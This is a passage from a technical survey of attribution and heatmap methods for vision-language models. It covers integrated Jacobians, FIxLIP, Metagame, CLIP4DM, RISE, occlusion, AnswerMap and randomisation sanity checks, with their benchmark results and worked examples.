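| Contribution to the score | Correct binding | Swapped binding |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" with the dog's patch | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| "ball" with the dog's patch | 0.02 | 0.10 |
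| "dog" with the ball's patch | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| "ball" with the ball's patch | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Total for either patch | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Total for either word | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Both models give the photograph and caption a score of 0.24. For both, a heatmap over the image shows two equally bright patches, and a heatmap over the caption shows two equally bright words. A deletion test doesn't distinguish the models either, because hiding the dog's patch lowers each score by 0.12. Only the scores for word and region pairs show that the second model matches "dog" to the ball.

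An investigator could instead shorten the caption to "dog" and draw a heatmap for that caption. The map would show where the model finds a dog when the caption mentions nothing else. But CLIP's text encoder mixes the words of a caption before it produces a vector, so "dog" may contribute something different in the caption "a dog chasing a ball".

Pair scores would be easy to compute if each encoder just added up one vector per patch or per word. With an image vector u₁ + u₂ and a caption vector w₁ + w₂, the score is

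s = u₁·w₁ + u₁·w₂ + u₂·w₁ + u₂·w₂

and every term belongs to one patch and one word. Real encoders don't work like this, since their layers mix the vectors repeatedly. A shortcut known as ITSM multiplies patch and word vectors anyway, and it does badly in the tests below.

### Integrated Jacobians

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, deal with the mixing by calculus. They choose two reference inputs that should carry no information, a black image a₀ and a text b₀ made of padding tokens. For an image a and a caption b, they start from

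s(a, b) − s(a₀, b) − s(a, b₀) + s(a₀, b₀)

The expression subtracts the caption's score with a blank picture and the picture's score with a blank caption. The last term adds back the amount that both subtractions removed. If the four scores were 0.30, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.04, the expression would equal 0.23, which the method divides among word and region pairs.

The expression also equals a double integral of the second derivative ∂²s/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ as the image changes from black to the photograph and the text from padding to the caption. This derivative measures how much a small change in image feature i alters the effect of text feature j. Because s = Σₖ gₖ(x)hₖ(y) and neither encoder receives the other's input, the double integral splits into two single integrals. This split fails for generative models, which mix image and text inside one network. Their interaction scores need other methods, such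 as computing second derivatives of the whole network or hiding parts of the input.

Each single integral averages an encoder's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, along a straight line from the reference to the real input. For the image encoder,

Jᵃₖᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂gₖ(a₀ + α(a − a₀))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice Moeller and colleagues average over 50 points on the line. This also reduces the saturation problem of ordinary gradients, because the line passes through points where the features are still weak. The text encoder has its own integrated Jacobian Jᵇ, and the attribution matrix combines the two:

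Aᵢⱼ = (a − a₀)ᵢ (Σₖ Jᵃₖᵢ Jᵇₖⱼ) (b − b₀)ⱼ

The entries of A add up to the four-term expression, apart from numerical integration error. If the three scores involving a reference are close to zero, the entries also add up to approximately s(a, b). Each patch and each word has hundreds of features, so the last step sums over them to give one number per patch-word pair. The numbers for "dog" form a heatmap for that word alone, and a negative number means that the pair lowered the score.

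The method could trace the score back to the pixels, but that takes a great deal of computation, so Moeller and colleagues usually stop at the second-to-last hidden layer of each encoder. As with other maps over hidden layers, a high score for "dog" at one position may therefore reflect pixels elsewhere in the image.

They ran a deletion test on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions and object boxes. They removed patches in order of attribution, left the caption unchanged, and measured the area under the score curve, which is smaller when the score falls faster. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, the area was 16.3, compared with 20.5 when patches were removed in random order. Two versions of ITSM had areas of 20.9 and 24.0, no better than random. The test supports the patch totals, but as in the dog and ball case, it gives little evidence about which word each patch was matched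 to.

Changing a single word tests the pairing more directly. Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in a caption with a plausible wrong one and measured the change in the overall score and in the attribution to the box around the true object. Both fell in about 95% of cases in a hand-annotated COCO sample. In captions generated from templates, the score fell in 89% of cases and the attribution in 74%.

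### How well words match their boxes

Moeller and colleagues then compared the heatmap of each object word with the object's box. The pointing game counts how often the brightest patch falls inside the box. A second measure, called energy, is the share of the positive attribution that lies inside it. They used only objects that appear once in the image and have a box larger than one patch, which left about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO and 8,000 from Flickr30k.

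| Model (both ViT-B/16) | COCO: peak in box | COCO: median energy | Flickr30k: peak in box | Flickr30k: median energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 79.0% | 72.3% | 72.1% | 64.4% |
| OpenAI, fine-tuned | 82.9% | 78.0% | 79.0% | 73.4% |
| LAION | 63.3% | 49.4% | 52.0% | 38.2% |
| LAION, fine-tuned | 83.2% | 71.1% | 61.8% | 54.6% |

The LAION model is an open reimplementation of CLIP trained on the public LAION dataset. The researchers fine-tuned the models with the ordinary contrastive objective, using captions from the same dataset as the test. They used no boxes in training, so the higher overlap doesn't come from training the models to produce it, as it could in *Saliency-R1*. Moeller and colleagues conclude that the original models generalise poorly beyond their training domain and need explicit exposure to some kinds of object.

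The average also hides large differences between objects. In the LAION model, mean energy ranged from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards, and mobile phones and baseball bats also scored low. Object size probably explains some of this, because a uniform heatmap would score 0.5 on a sheep that fills half the picture and 0.02 on a phone that fills a fiftieth of it. Size can't explain everything, since fine-tuning improved most classes while the objects stayed the same size.

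In images with two different objects, a word's attribution to its own object was positive in 97% of cases, and its attribution to the other object was negative in 66%. A mismatch can therefore lower a caption's CLIP score, just as a match can raise it. The exceptions tend to come from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as kitchens, bathrooms and tennis courts.

Moeller and colleagues also sorted by hand about 200 failures from each of three models, counting as failures cases in which less than 20% of the energy fell inside the box. About half involved such correlated scenes. The rest were attributions that spilled slightly over the edge of the box, partly hidden objects, real misidentifications and unusual scenes. As with the court-detecting model, a heatmap that misses the box in a correlated scene may still be faithful.

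### Pair scores from hidden patches and words

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, use no gradients. Their method, FIxLIP, hides many combinations of patches and words and records the score each time. It borrows its mathematics from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the patches and words, a team M is whatever remains visible, and its winnings ν(M) are the model's similarity score. FIxLIP then looks for the numbers e that best predict the score of every team:

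ν(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over the visible patches and words, and the second over all visible pairs. "Best" means the smallest average squared error over random masks in which each player stays visible with probability p. For a pair, the solution is the average of

ν(M with i and j) − ν(M with i) − ν(M with j) + ν(M)

over random teams M of the other players. Game theorists call this average a weighted Banzhaf interaction. It has the same four-term form as the starting point of Moeller and colleagues, but it removes one patch and one word at a time instead of the whole image and the whole caption.

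FIxLIP also scores pairs of patches and pairs of words, so it can show when the two members of a pair are redundant. Suppose a photograph contains two rackets, and the score rises by 0.10 whether one or both are visible. The interaction between their patches is then 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0 = −0.10. A method that scores only word-patch pairs cannot represent this redundancy.

The choice of p determines which masked inputs count most. At p = 0.5, every mask has equal weight, but a typical mask hides about 25 of the 49 patches in a small CLIP model, leaving an image that hardly looks like a photograph. At p = 0.7, a typical mask hides about 15. In tests on 1,000 COCO pairs, Baniecki and colleagues found that p = 0.7 best predicted the effect of removing up to half of the input, while p = 0.3 did better beyond that. A high p is therefore suited to explaining why the model gave a particular photograph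 its score.

The main obstacle is the number of masks. A CLIP model with 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens has 2²²⁶ possible masks and 25,425 pairs. FIxLIP samples masks and, because the image and text encoders run separately, scores every masked image against every masked caption. For example, 2,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions need only 3,000 encoder runs but give two million scores. These scores are less informative than two million independent samples because they reuse the same masks, but this method still made the model's part of the computation over 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster.

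One example shows why pair scores are useful. CLIP correctly matched a photograph to a caption about a doll hanging between two parking meters, but the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar".

### Grids of one to four objects

Baniecki and colleagues tested whether an explanation distinguishes between objects by pasting four labelled photographs into a two-by-two grid and writing captions that named one to four of the objects. An interaction is correct if it is positive and links a word to its own photograph, or negative and links the word to a different one. The score is the share of total absolute interaction that is correct, and the random baseline is 0.25.

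They compared several kinds of map on CLIP ViT-B/32. Grad-ECLIP, a first-order method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, multiplies two numbers for each patch. The first measures how far the patch's features raise the score according to the gradient, and the second measures how well the patch's key matches the query of the token that summarises the image. Grad-ECLIP's grid score fell from 0.68 with one object to 0.28 with four. The grid score rose from 0.73 to 0.92 for Integrated Jacobians and from 0.83 to 0.85 for FIxLIP with p = 0.7.

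The first-order map's score collapses largely because of arithmetic. If a map has no negative values and the same map is used for every word, each photograph's share of the brightness is correct for at most one word. With n words, the score cannot exceed 1/n. With four, it is exactly 0.25, even if the map outlines all four objects perfectly. The result confirms the point of the dog and ball example on real images, but it doesn't measure how well Grad-ECLIP finds objects.

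First-order maps can still give pair scores if the investigator varies the caption. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) draw a map for every subset of the caption's words and record each patch's brightness. They then compute each word's Shapley value, which is its average effect on a patch's brightness over all orders of adding the words. In the correctly bound model above, the dog's patch has brightness 0.12 with both words, 0.10 with "dog" alone, 0.02 with "ball" alone and 0 with neither. Adding "dog" raises the brightness by 0.10 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value for that patch is 0.10. In the swapped model, it would be 0.02.

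They applied this to Grad-ECLIP and two other maps. One, which they call generic attention, is the gradient-weighted relevance of Chefer, Gur and Wolf. The other is MaskCLIP, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022. It sends each patch's vector separately through the last steps of the image encoder and compares the result with the caption's vector. Each cell below gives the grid score with one object, then with four.

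| Method | CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP-2 ViT-B/32 | SigLIP-2 ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic attention | 0.77 → 0.25 | 0.50 → 0.25 | 0.47 → 0.25 |
| Generic attention with Metagame | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.80 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.30 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.29 | 0.89 → 0.31 |
| MaskCLIP with Metagame | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.86 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.71 → 0.25 | 0.68 → 0.25 | 0.54 → 0.25 |
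| Grad-ECLIP with Metagame | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.71 → 0.91 | 0.75 → 0.87 |
| FIxLIP | 0.76 → 0.79 | 0.87 → 0.88 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.71 → 0.86 | 0.51 → 0.46 | 0.72 → 0.48 |

Integrated Jacobians did well on CLIP and poorly on SigLIP-2. Other methods scored 0.80 or more with four objects on the same SigLIP-2 encoders, so poor grounding in the models is probably not the reason. The method may suit SigLIP-2 less well, or Baniecki and colleagues, who promote a rival method, may have adapted it badly. MaskCLIP's maps were uninterpretable for the much larger MetaCLIP-2, possibly because the encoder's 32 layers had mixed the patches so thoroughly that no vector still represented its own position. A method's success on one encoder doesn't reliably predict its success on another, and a grid of known objects is an easy way to check.

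The grid is an easy test in one important respect, because the fish, koala, balloon and laptop are unrelated and each sits in its own photograph. This rules out the correlated scenes that caused half of CLIP's worst failures on COCO, so a score of 0.9 is weak evidence that the method can separate objects that often appear together, such as rackets and tennis courts.

In a deletion test by Moeller and colleagues, integrated Jacobians ranked patches better than every alternative they tested. But in the 2025 FIxLIP experiments, which removed patches and words together, the method failed to find the right ranking. Baniecki and colleagues suggest that this is because it leaves out the effects of single tokens and of pairs within the image or within the caption. Those effects matter much more when both inputs change than when the caption stays whole. The FIxLIP test also favored FIxLIP, because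 it masks inputs in much the same way as the procedure that fits FIxLIP's scores.

### Which word doesn't fit?

Sometimes an auditor has a caption that may be wrong and wants to find the wrong word. Nam, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, adapt gradient-weighted relevance to this task. Their method, CLIP4DM, applies it to CLIP's text encoder but keeps the negative products:

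R = mean over heads and layers of (∂s/∂A ⊙ A)

The average covers the last three layers. CLIP takes its caption vector from the end-of-text token. That token's row of R contains a number for each word, and CLIP4DM flags a word if its number falls below a small negative threshold.

FOIL is a benchmark of COCO captions in which one noun has been swapped for a similar one. With a large CLIP model, the lowest-scoring word was the swapped-in noun in 83.6% of cases. ALOHa, which combines an object detector, a language model and reference captions, identified the wrong word in 40.0%. On a version with more varied objects, the figures were 71.6% and 45.2%. A textual deletion test, which removes words one at a time and measures how the score changes, identified only 56.6% on that version and took about ten times as long.

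Real mistakes are harder to detect. HAT is a set of 400 human-checked captions, and most of its errors come from captioning models. CLIP4DM's accuracy on it was 34.8%, compared with 20.3% for ALOHa. On prompts for generated images, a loose threshold caught 52% of the mismatched words, but only 37% of the flagged words were mismatched. A stricter threshold raised that share to 49% but caught only 23% of the mismatched words. Nam and colleagues report that the method caught 34% of wrong nouns, 19% of wrong adjectives, 13% of wrong prepositions and 8% of wrong numbers, which fits CLIP's known trouble with relations and word order.

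CLIP4DM gives one total per word, so it can detect a word that matches nothing in the image but not one that matches the wrong region. In the swapped model above, "dog" and "ball" both have a total of 0.12, which is high enough that the method would flag neither.

### A comparison with human gaze

In 1999, the psychologists Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide showed people a picture of a boy with a cake and several toys while they listened to a sentence. When the sentence began "The boy will eat", people looked at the cake before they heard the word "cake", but they didn't single it out when the sentence began "The boy will move". *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) examines whether pair scores in CLIP follow the same pattern.

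They computed integrated Jacobians for the 18 original pictures with four CLIP models, then added up the scores of the words heard so far. CLIP's text encoder processes each word using only that word and the ones before it, so the final noun can't affect the scores for "eat". They set negative scores to zero, scaled the rest to sum to one, and subtracted the average score of the other objects from the target's score. Before the noun, this preference for the target was 0.267 higher after a verb like "eat" than after one like "move". After the noun, the difference was 0.033, too small to distinguish from zero.

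The match is with the general pattern of gaze rather than with where individual people looked, and it is evidence only of plausibility, not of faithfulness. The more useful lesson for an auditor is that a word's attribution can land on an object the word doesn't name. Shankar and colleagues point out that the models may just have learned that "eat" and cakes go together. If so, a bright cake in the heatmap for "eat" reflects an association that would exist even if the boy were nowhere near the cake.

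Moeller and colleagues read negative scores as CLIP penalising a mismatch, whereas Shankar and colleagues discard them as generally unreliable. They also excluded a fifth model because its attributions to the target were already negative when the verb began, which they put down to a fault in that model or in their processing. CLIP4DM's success shows that negative values can carry information, but CLIP4DM has a different formula and uses negative values only in the text encoder.

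### References, masks and cost

Every pair score depends on the substitute input that the real input is compared with. In the formula for integrated Jacobians, the factor (a − a₀) is zero wherever the image matches the reference. With a black reference, attributing the score to pixels would give a black dog's fur a value near zero, however much the model relied on it. Attributing to a hidden layer instead reduces the problem, because a dark patch in a photograph usually has a different vector there than a patch in an all-black image.

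In the example with four scores, the pair scores add up to 0.23, but the model's score is 0.30. Reading the pair scores as shares of 0.30 ignores the 0.07 that comes from the reference scores. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the approximate and exact versions agreed very well, but the three reference scores take little compute, so an auditor can simply check them.

FIxLIP includes a constant e₀ for the score of an empty input, so that score doesn't have to be zero. Its weakness is that it uses masked images, which are unlike the images CLIP was trained on. Integrated Jacobians only partly avoid this problem, because the points between a black image and a photograph are also unnatural inputs. Metagame keeps the whole image and removes words only from the caption. Its grid scores differed by at most 0.05 across three ways of removing words, but it doesn't measure how patches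 depend on one another.

Pairs may also be too simple. To check "a black dog", an auditor needs to know whether "black" and "dog" together point to the same patch. FIxLIP does not score anything larger than a pair, but Baniecki and colleagues show that Metagame can score two words jointly against a patch. In one of their photographs, this separated a black dog from another dog, but they offer it as an illustration and do not measure the accuracy of these joint scores.

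Computing time and memory limit these methods in practice. A first-order map takes about a second. FIxLIP used about two million similarity scores per image-caption pair in its main experiments. The available code for integrated Jacobians ran out of memory on CLIP ViT-B/16 when captions exceeded 24 tokens, a common length in COCO. CLIP4DM processed about seven captions a second on a single older graphics card, roughly 44 times as many as ALOHa.

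## Testing heatmaps by hiding parts of the image

FIxLIP explains a contrastive model's score by hiding patches and words. Hiding parts of the image also works for generative models and requires only their output probabilities. Researchers use it both to make heatmaps and to test heatmaps from any source. A heatmap made by hiding regions therefore has an advantage in a test that hides regions, which affects several comparisons in this section.

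### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014, is the simplest method. An investigator slides a grey square over the image and records how much the model's confidence falls at each position. This gives the effect of hiding a region, f(I, T) − f(I without R, T), for each region R that the square covers, instead of for one region chosen in advance. An image of 224 × 224 pixels requires 441 runs of the model if the square is 64 pixels wide and moves 8 pixels at a time.

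Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice. If an image shows two rackets, covering either one may leave the answer unchanged, making both look unimportant. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) instead hide random combinations of regions, some of which would cover both rackets. To make each mask, they fill a 7 × 7 grid with random zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, and shift it by a random distance. They avoid masking pixels independently because slight changes to scattered pixels can greatly change a model's confidence.

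A pixel's importance is the model's average confidence over the masks that leave the pixel visible. With N random masks M₁ to M_N, the estimate for pixel λ is

S(λ) ≈ Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ) / (N · E[M])

where ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average share of the image that stays visible.

Suppose an image has two regions, a racket and a court. The probability of "yes" is 0.90 with both visible, 0.85 with only the racket, 0.20 with only the court and 0.10 with neither. The racket scores (0.90 + 0.85)/2 = 0.875 and the court (0.90 + 0.20)/2 = 0.55. The court's score is only slightly above the 0.51 that a third region with no effect would get, which is the average over all four cases, so only differences within a RISE map are meaningful.

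One of these maps showed that a classifier had found a cow in a photograph of sheep because of a black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues also applied RISE to captions, replacing the class probability with the probability of the next word given the image and the words before it. This produced separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in one caption, and the method can also map words that the model never wrote. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since they used 4,000 to 8,000 masks per image, and some maps were still noisy.

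### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues also turned the deletion test into a curve. Let Iₖ be the fraction k of the image that a heatmap ranks highest. An experimenter hides more and more of the image in that order and measures the area under the confidence curve. For insertion, the experimenter starts from an image without detail and reveals the same regions in the same order:

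deletion = ∫₀¹ f(I without Iₖ, T) dk

insertion = ∫₀¹ f(Iₖ alone, T) dk

A good heatmap has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. If confidence falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 as the first tenth of the image is removed, then stays at 0.1, the deletion area is 0.14. If the same drop is spread evenly over the removal of the whole image, the area is 0.50.

For the classifier ResNet50 on ImageNet, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727. Grad-CAM had areas of 0.123 and 0.677, and the sliding square had 0.142 and 0.662. Petsiuk and colleagues preferred deletion and insertion curves to boxes drawn by people because a model may recognise a car by the road beneath it.

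*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on the deletion curve and more spread-out maps do better on the insertion curve, and uses this to explain RISE's strong insertion scores. Its preferred test is deletion, because deletion starts from the real image while insertion starts far away from it. Researchers who report only one curve may therefore be measuring how spread out a map is as well as how faithful it is.

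Gong and colleagues report that the heatmap technique behind *Saliency-R1* matches or beats leading alternatives on both curves. This result is about the heatmaps, not the training that used them.

### When the text carries the answer

Ky and colleagues point out that deletion can give a perfect heatmap the worst possible score. Suppose a model can answer a question with confidence 1.0 from the image or the text alone. Hiding any part of the image leaves the confidence at 1.0, so the deletion area is 1.0 even for a map that marks exactly the right region. The insertion area is also 1.0, which is the best possible score, but a random map would get it too.

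However, Ky and colleagues use the human-drawn box as their perfect heatmap. If hiding the racket doesn't change the answer, the answer doesn't depend on that region, and the flat curve correctly shows this.

Redundancy is a more serious problem for comparing heatmap methods. If the text already supplies the answers to many benchmark questions, good and bad methods score alike on those questions, and chance has more influence on the ranking. A simple precaution is to hide the whole image first and see which answers change. In experiments with Qwen3-VL-4B, *AnswerMap* found that hiding the region its map ranked highest changed 57.4% of the answers that needed the image and 22.0% of those that did not. The 22.0% is probably above zero because a partly hidden image can mislead a model that would have guessed correctly without any image.

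Ky and colleagues ranked methods once by hiding image patches and once by hiding words, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.06, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). They present this as evidence of what they call an evaluation collapse. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a method could be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words.

Their results for Qwen2.5-VL are more troubling because no method did noticeably better than random. Insertion minus deletion for the image lay between −0.005 and 0.008 for every method on every dataset, while rollout reached 0.15 and 0.21 for the other two models on one of the same datasets. Redundancy could explain the near-zero scores, but so could a technical fault, such as heatmaps that didn't line up with Qwen's patches.

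### Synergistic Faithfulness

The measure that Ky and colleagues propose, Synergistic Faithfulness, tests image and text together. For each k, they hide the top-ranked patches, the top-ranked words, or both, and compute

interaction = f(both hidden) − f(patches hidden) − f(words hidden) + f(nothing hidden)

This has the same form as the pair interactions for contrastive models. It measures how much of the effect of hiding the patches depends on the words being there.

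| Case | Nothing hidden | Region hidden | Word hidden | Both hidden | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both needed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Text is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 |

If the word and the region affect the score separately, the sum is 0.2 − 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 0, because hiding the region lowers the score by 0.1 whether or not the word is visible. If the model needs both, the sum is 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.6.

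The last row is the case of perfect redundancy that motivated the measure, and the formula still scores it wrongly. A map that finds the redundant evidence gets −0.7, which is lower than the 0 given to a map that picks regions and words with no effect. Synergistic Faithfulness is better described as a test of whether a map finds evidence that works only in combination. This is close to a test of grounding, but a model can also depend on a region without such an interaction, as in the first row.

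The full measure averages the area under the curve given by the formula above as k grows and the area from an insertion version, which starts with a heavily blurred image and blank text. To check the measure, Ky and colleagues computed exact Shapley interactions for 200 examples after grouping the patches and words into eight players. The measure had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the exact results and took 11 seconds per example, compared with 281 for the exact computation.

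They then compared eight methods and a random baseline on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a two-billion-parameter InternVL model. The datasets were RePOPE, which has yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, and the multiple-choice benchmarks CVBench and MMStar.

| Method | Average score | Advantage over random, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.029 |
| Rollout | 0.101 | 0.028 |
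| Gradient-weighted relevance | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Input × gradient | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Random | 0.073 | 0 |

The adjustment removes differences between models, datasets and questions. AttnLRP, adapted from work on language models, scores higher than TAM and LLaVA-CAM, which were designed for vision-language models. But a random map gets more than 70% of AttnLRP's score, and a single method's scores typically vary by about 0.13 from one example to the next, so the ranking holds on average but is little help in judging a single map.

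The rankings from this test also depend as much on how each method was implemented as on the method itself. For example, Ky and colleagues had to leave out a rule recommended for AttnLRP in the vision encoder because it caused numerical errors, and they approximated integrated gradients with only five steps.

They suspect that TAM and LLaVA-CAM mostly highlight conspicuous objects. When the model was asked how many scarves were in a picture, both heatmaps highlighted a bright red mat on the ground. But the mat may have influenced the model, and only hiding it would show whether it did.

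### AnswerMap: one band at a time

Occlusion measures whether a region is necessary when the model can see everything else. *AnswerMap* measures whether a part of the image is sufficient on its own, by showing the model K horizontal and K vertical bands one at a time. If z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two replies, the probability of "yes" for a band is

p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

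The value of the cell where row i crosses column j is the product

Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ(row) × pⱼ(column)

and the table of all these products is called the outer product. If the racket's row has a probability of 0.9 and its column 0.8, their cell gets 0.72. A cell in the same row but in a column with probability 0.05 gets only 0.045. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid.

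Multiplying rows and columns creates false positives when the object appears twice. If one racket is at the top left and another is at the bottom right, the heatmap also highlights the top right and bottom left. Very thin bands are also a problem because the model can no longer recognise what they show. Combining a 3 × 3 grid with a 5 × 5 grid gave slightly better locations than the 8 × 8 grid, using the same 16 runs.

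*AnswerMap* applies two tests. The first compares the map with the point the model gives for the object, again using AUC. The second greys out the eight highest-ranked cells of an 8 × 8 grid and counts how many correct answers change. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-4B. The points come from RefCOCOg, a set of descriptions of objects in photographs. TextVQA is a set of questions about text in images.

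| Map | AUC at the model's own point | TextVQA answers changed | GQA answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 | 0.85 | 52.3% | – |
| AnswerMap, 8 × 8 | 0.82 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 0.66 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 0.69 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Rollout | 0.46 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
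| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The pointing test provides little evidence about faithfulness. Asking a model where the racket is and asking it which bands contain a racket both measure its ability to locate the racket, so the answers should agree. The court-detecting model from the first section could locate the racket perfectly by both methods and still answer "yes" because of the court.

The deletion test is better evidence, and AnswerMap has little advantage over occlusion there. The gap was 4.6 percentage points on Qwen3-VL-4B and less than one point on each of three other models. AnswerMap's main advantage is that it needs only a quarter of the runs to reach the same result.

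Recognising something in an isolated band does not by itself show what drove the original answer, which may have relied on the surroundings or the wording of the question. *AnswerMap* tested this directly using the map's highest value, which measures how strongly the model recognises the object anywhere. This value predicted whether an answer needed the image no better than chance (AUC 0.49).

The paper argues that its method guarantees reliance on the image, because the question is the same for every band and only the pixels can move the peak. Its controls support this. A blank image gives a flat map, and a map made from a different photograph has no relation to the model's point. But the guarantee covers only the map and answers calculated from it, not the answer the model gave when it saw the whole image. To test that answer, an auditor should treat the bright region as a candidate, hide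 it, and see whether the answer changes.

### Why the studies seem to disagree about attention

*AnswerMap* concludes that attention fails both of its tests, while Ky and colleagues conclude that attention-based methods are the most faithful. They disagree partly because they use "attention" for different methods. Ky and colleagues count AttnLRP and gradient-weighted relevance as attention-based, although both combine attention with information about its effect on the answer. *AnswerMap* uses the term for raw weights from a single layer, where sinks can hold much of the total. Gradient-weighted relevance changed about twice as many TextVQA answers as those raw weights, so the studies agree on this point.

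Rollout does not fit this explanation. It uses only raw attention weights, yet it almost tied with AttnLRP in one study and was barely better than random in the other. Differences between the metrics may explain some of this gap. Synergistic Faithfulness depends on how well a method ranks both words and patches, and it counts only their joint effects. *AnswerMap* leaves the question intact and counts changed answers. But rollout also did well when Ky and colleagues hid only patches, at least on LLaVA and InternVL.

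The choice of model probably explains more. On Qwen2.5-VL, rollout's Synergistic Faithfulness averaged 0.058 over the three datasets, compared with 0.057 for TAM and 0.052 for random maps. *AnswerMap*'s figures for rollout come from Qwen3-VL-4B, and in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, sinks held most of the attention on the image. Both studies therefore found rollout close to random on Qwen models. Running both measures on the same models would test this explanation.

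### What to put in the gap

Hiding part of an image means replacing it with something else, and the replacement can add evidence as well as remove it. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may classify an oval region revealed on a plain canvas as a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred copy of the photograph, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred region contained.

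Ky and colleagues used a strong blur for both because they thought black patches might make the model behave erratically. In *AnswerMap*'s deletion test, the choice of fill hardly mattered. A grey fill changed 53.4% of TextVQA answers and a blur changed 54.0%, compared with 8.2% and 8.7% for random regions. But those tests hid only an eighth of the image. Half of every deletion curve comes from images with more than half their area hidden, which look far less like the model's training data, so the early part of the curve is more reliable.

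Comparing with random regions, as Zhu and colleagues did, controls for the damage that any hole does, but not for the hole's shape. If a heatmap closely traces an object, such as a racket, the grey hole has the object's outline, and the model may still say "racket" because of that shape.

### Randomising the model instead of the image

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps by changing the model instead of the image. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back toward the input, and redrew the heatmap after each step. If a heatmap stays the same, it cannot be explaining what the model learned. They also compared heatmaps from models trained on shuffled labels with heatmaps from models trained on the correct labels.

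Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed however many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the values were scrambled, so the signed map had almost no correlation with the original. Someone looking at the map could easily have missed this change.

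Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the check is a poor way to rank methods. Pure noise does extremely well on it, because one noise map doesn't resemble another. A faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same after randomisation. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can respond to it either, and the patch should stay dark. Connections that skip layers, which are common in transformers, also carry information past the randomised weights. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation check but clearly better when the researchers hid regions of the image.

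The choice of similarity measure also matters. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a vision transformer for medical images and found that the RISE maps from before and after had a cosine similarity close to one, even though the ranking of the patches had deteriorated. This is likely with RISE because even the lowest scores in its maps are well above zero. If two patches score 0.55 and 0.51 before randomisation and 0.51 and 0.55 after it, their order reverses, but the cosine similarity is still 0.997.

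Heatmaps that agree better with human annotations can do worse on the randomisation check. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop-disease classifier on 40 images. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM did. But after the classifier's final layer was randomised, the SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. Much of the SmoothGrad map came from edges and textures in the leaf rather than from what the classifier had learned about disease.

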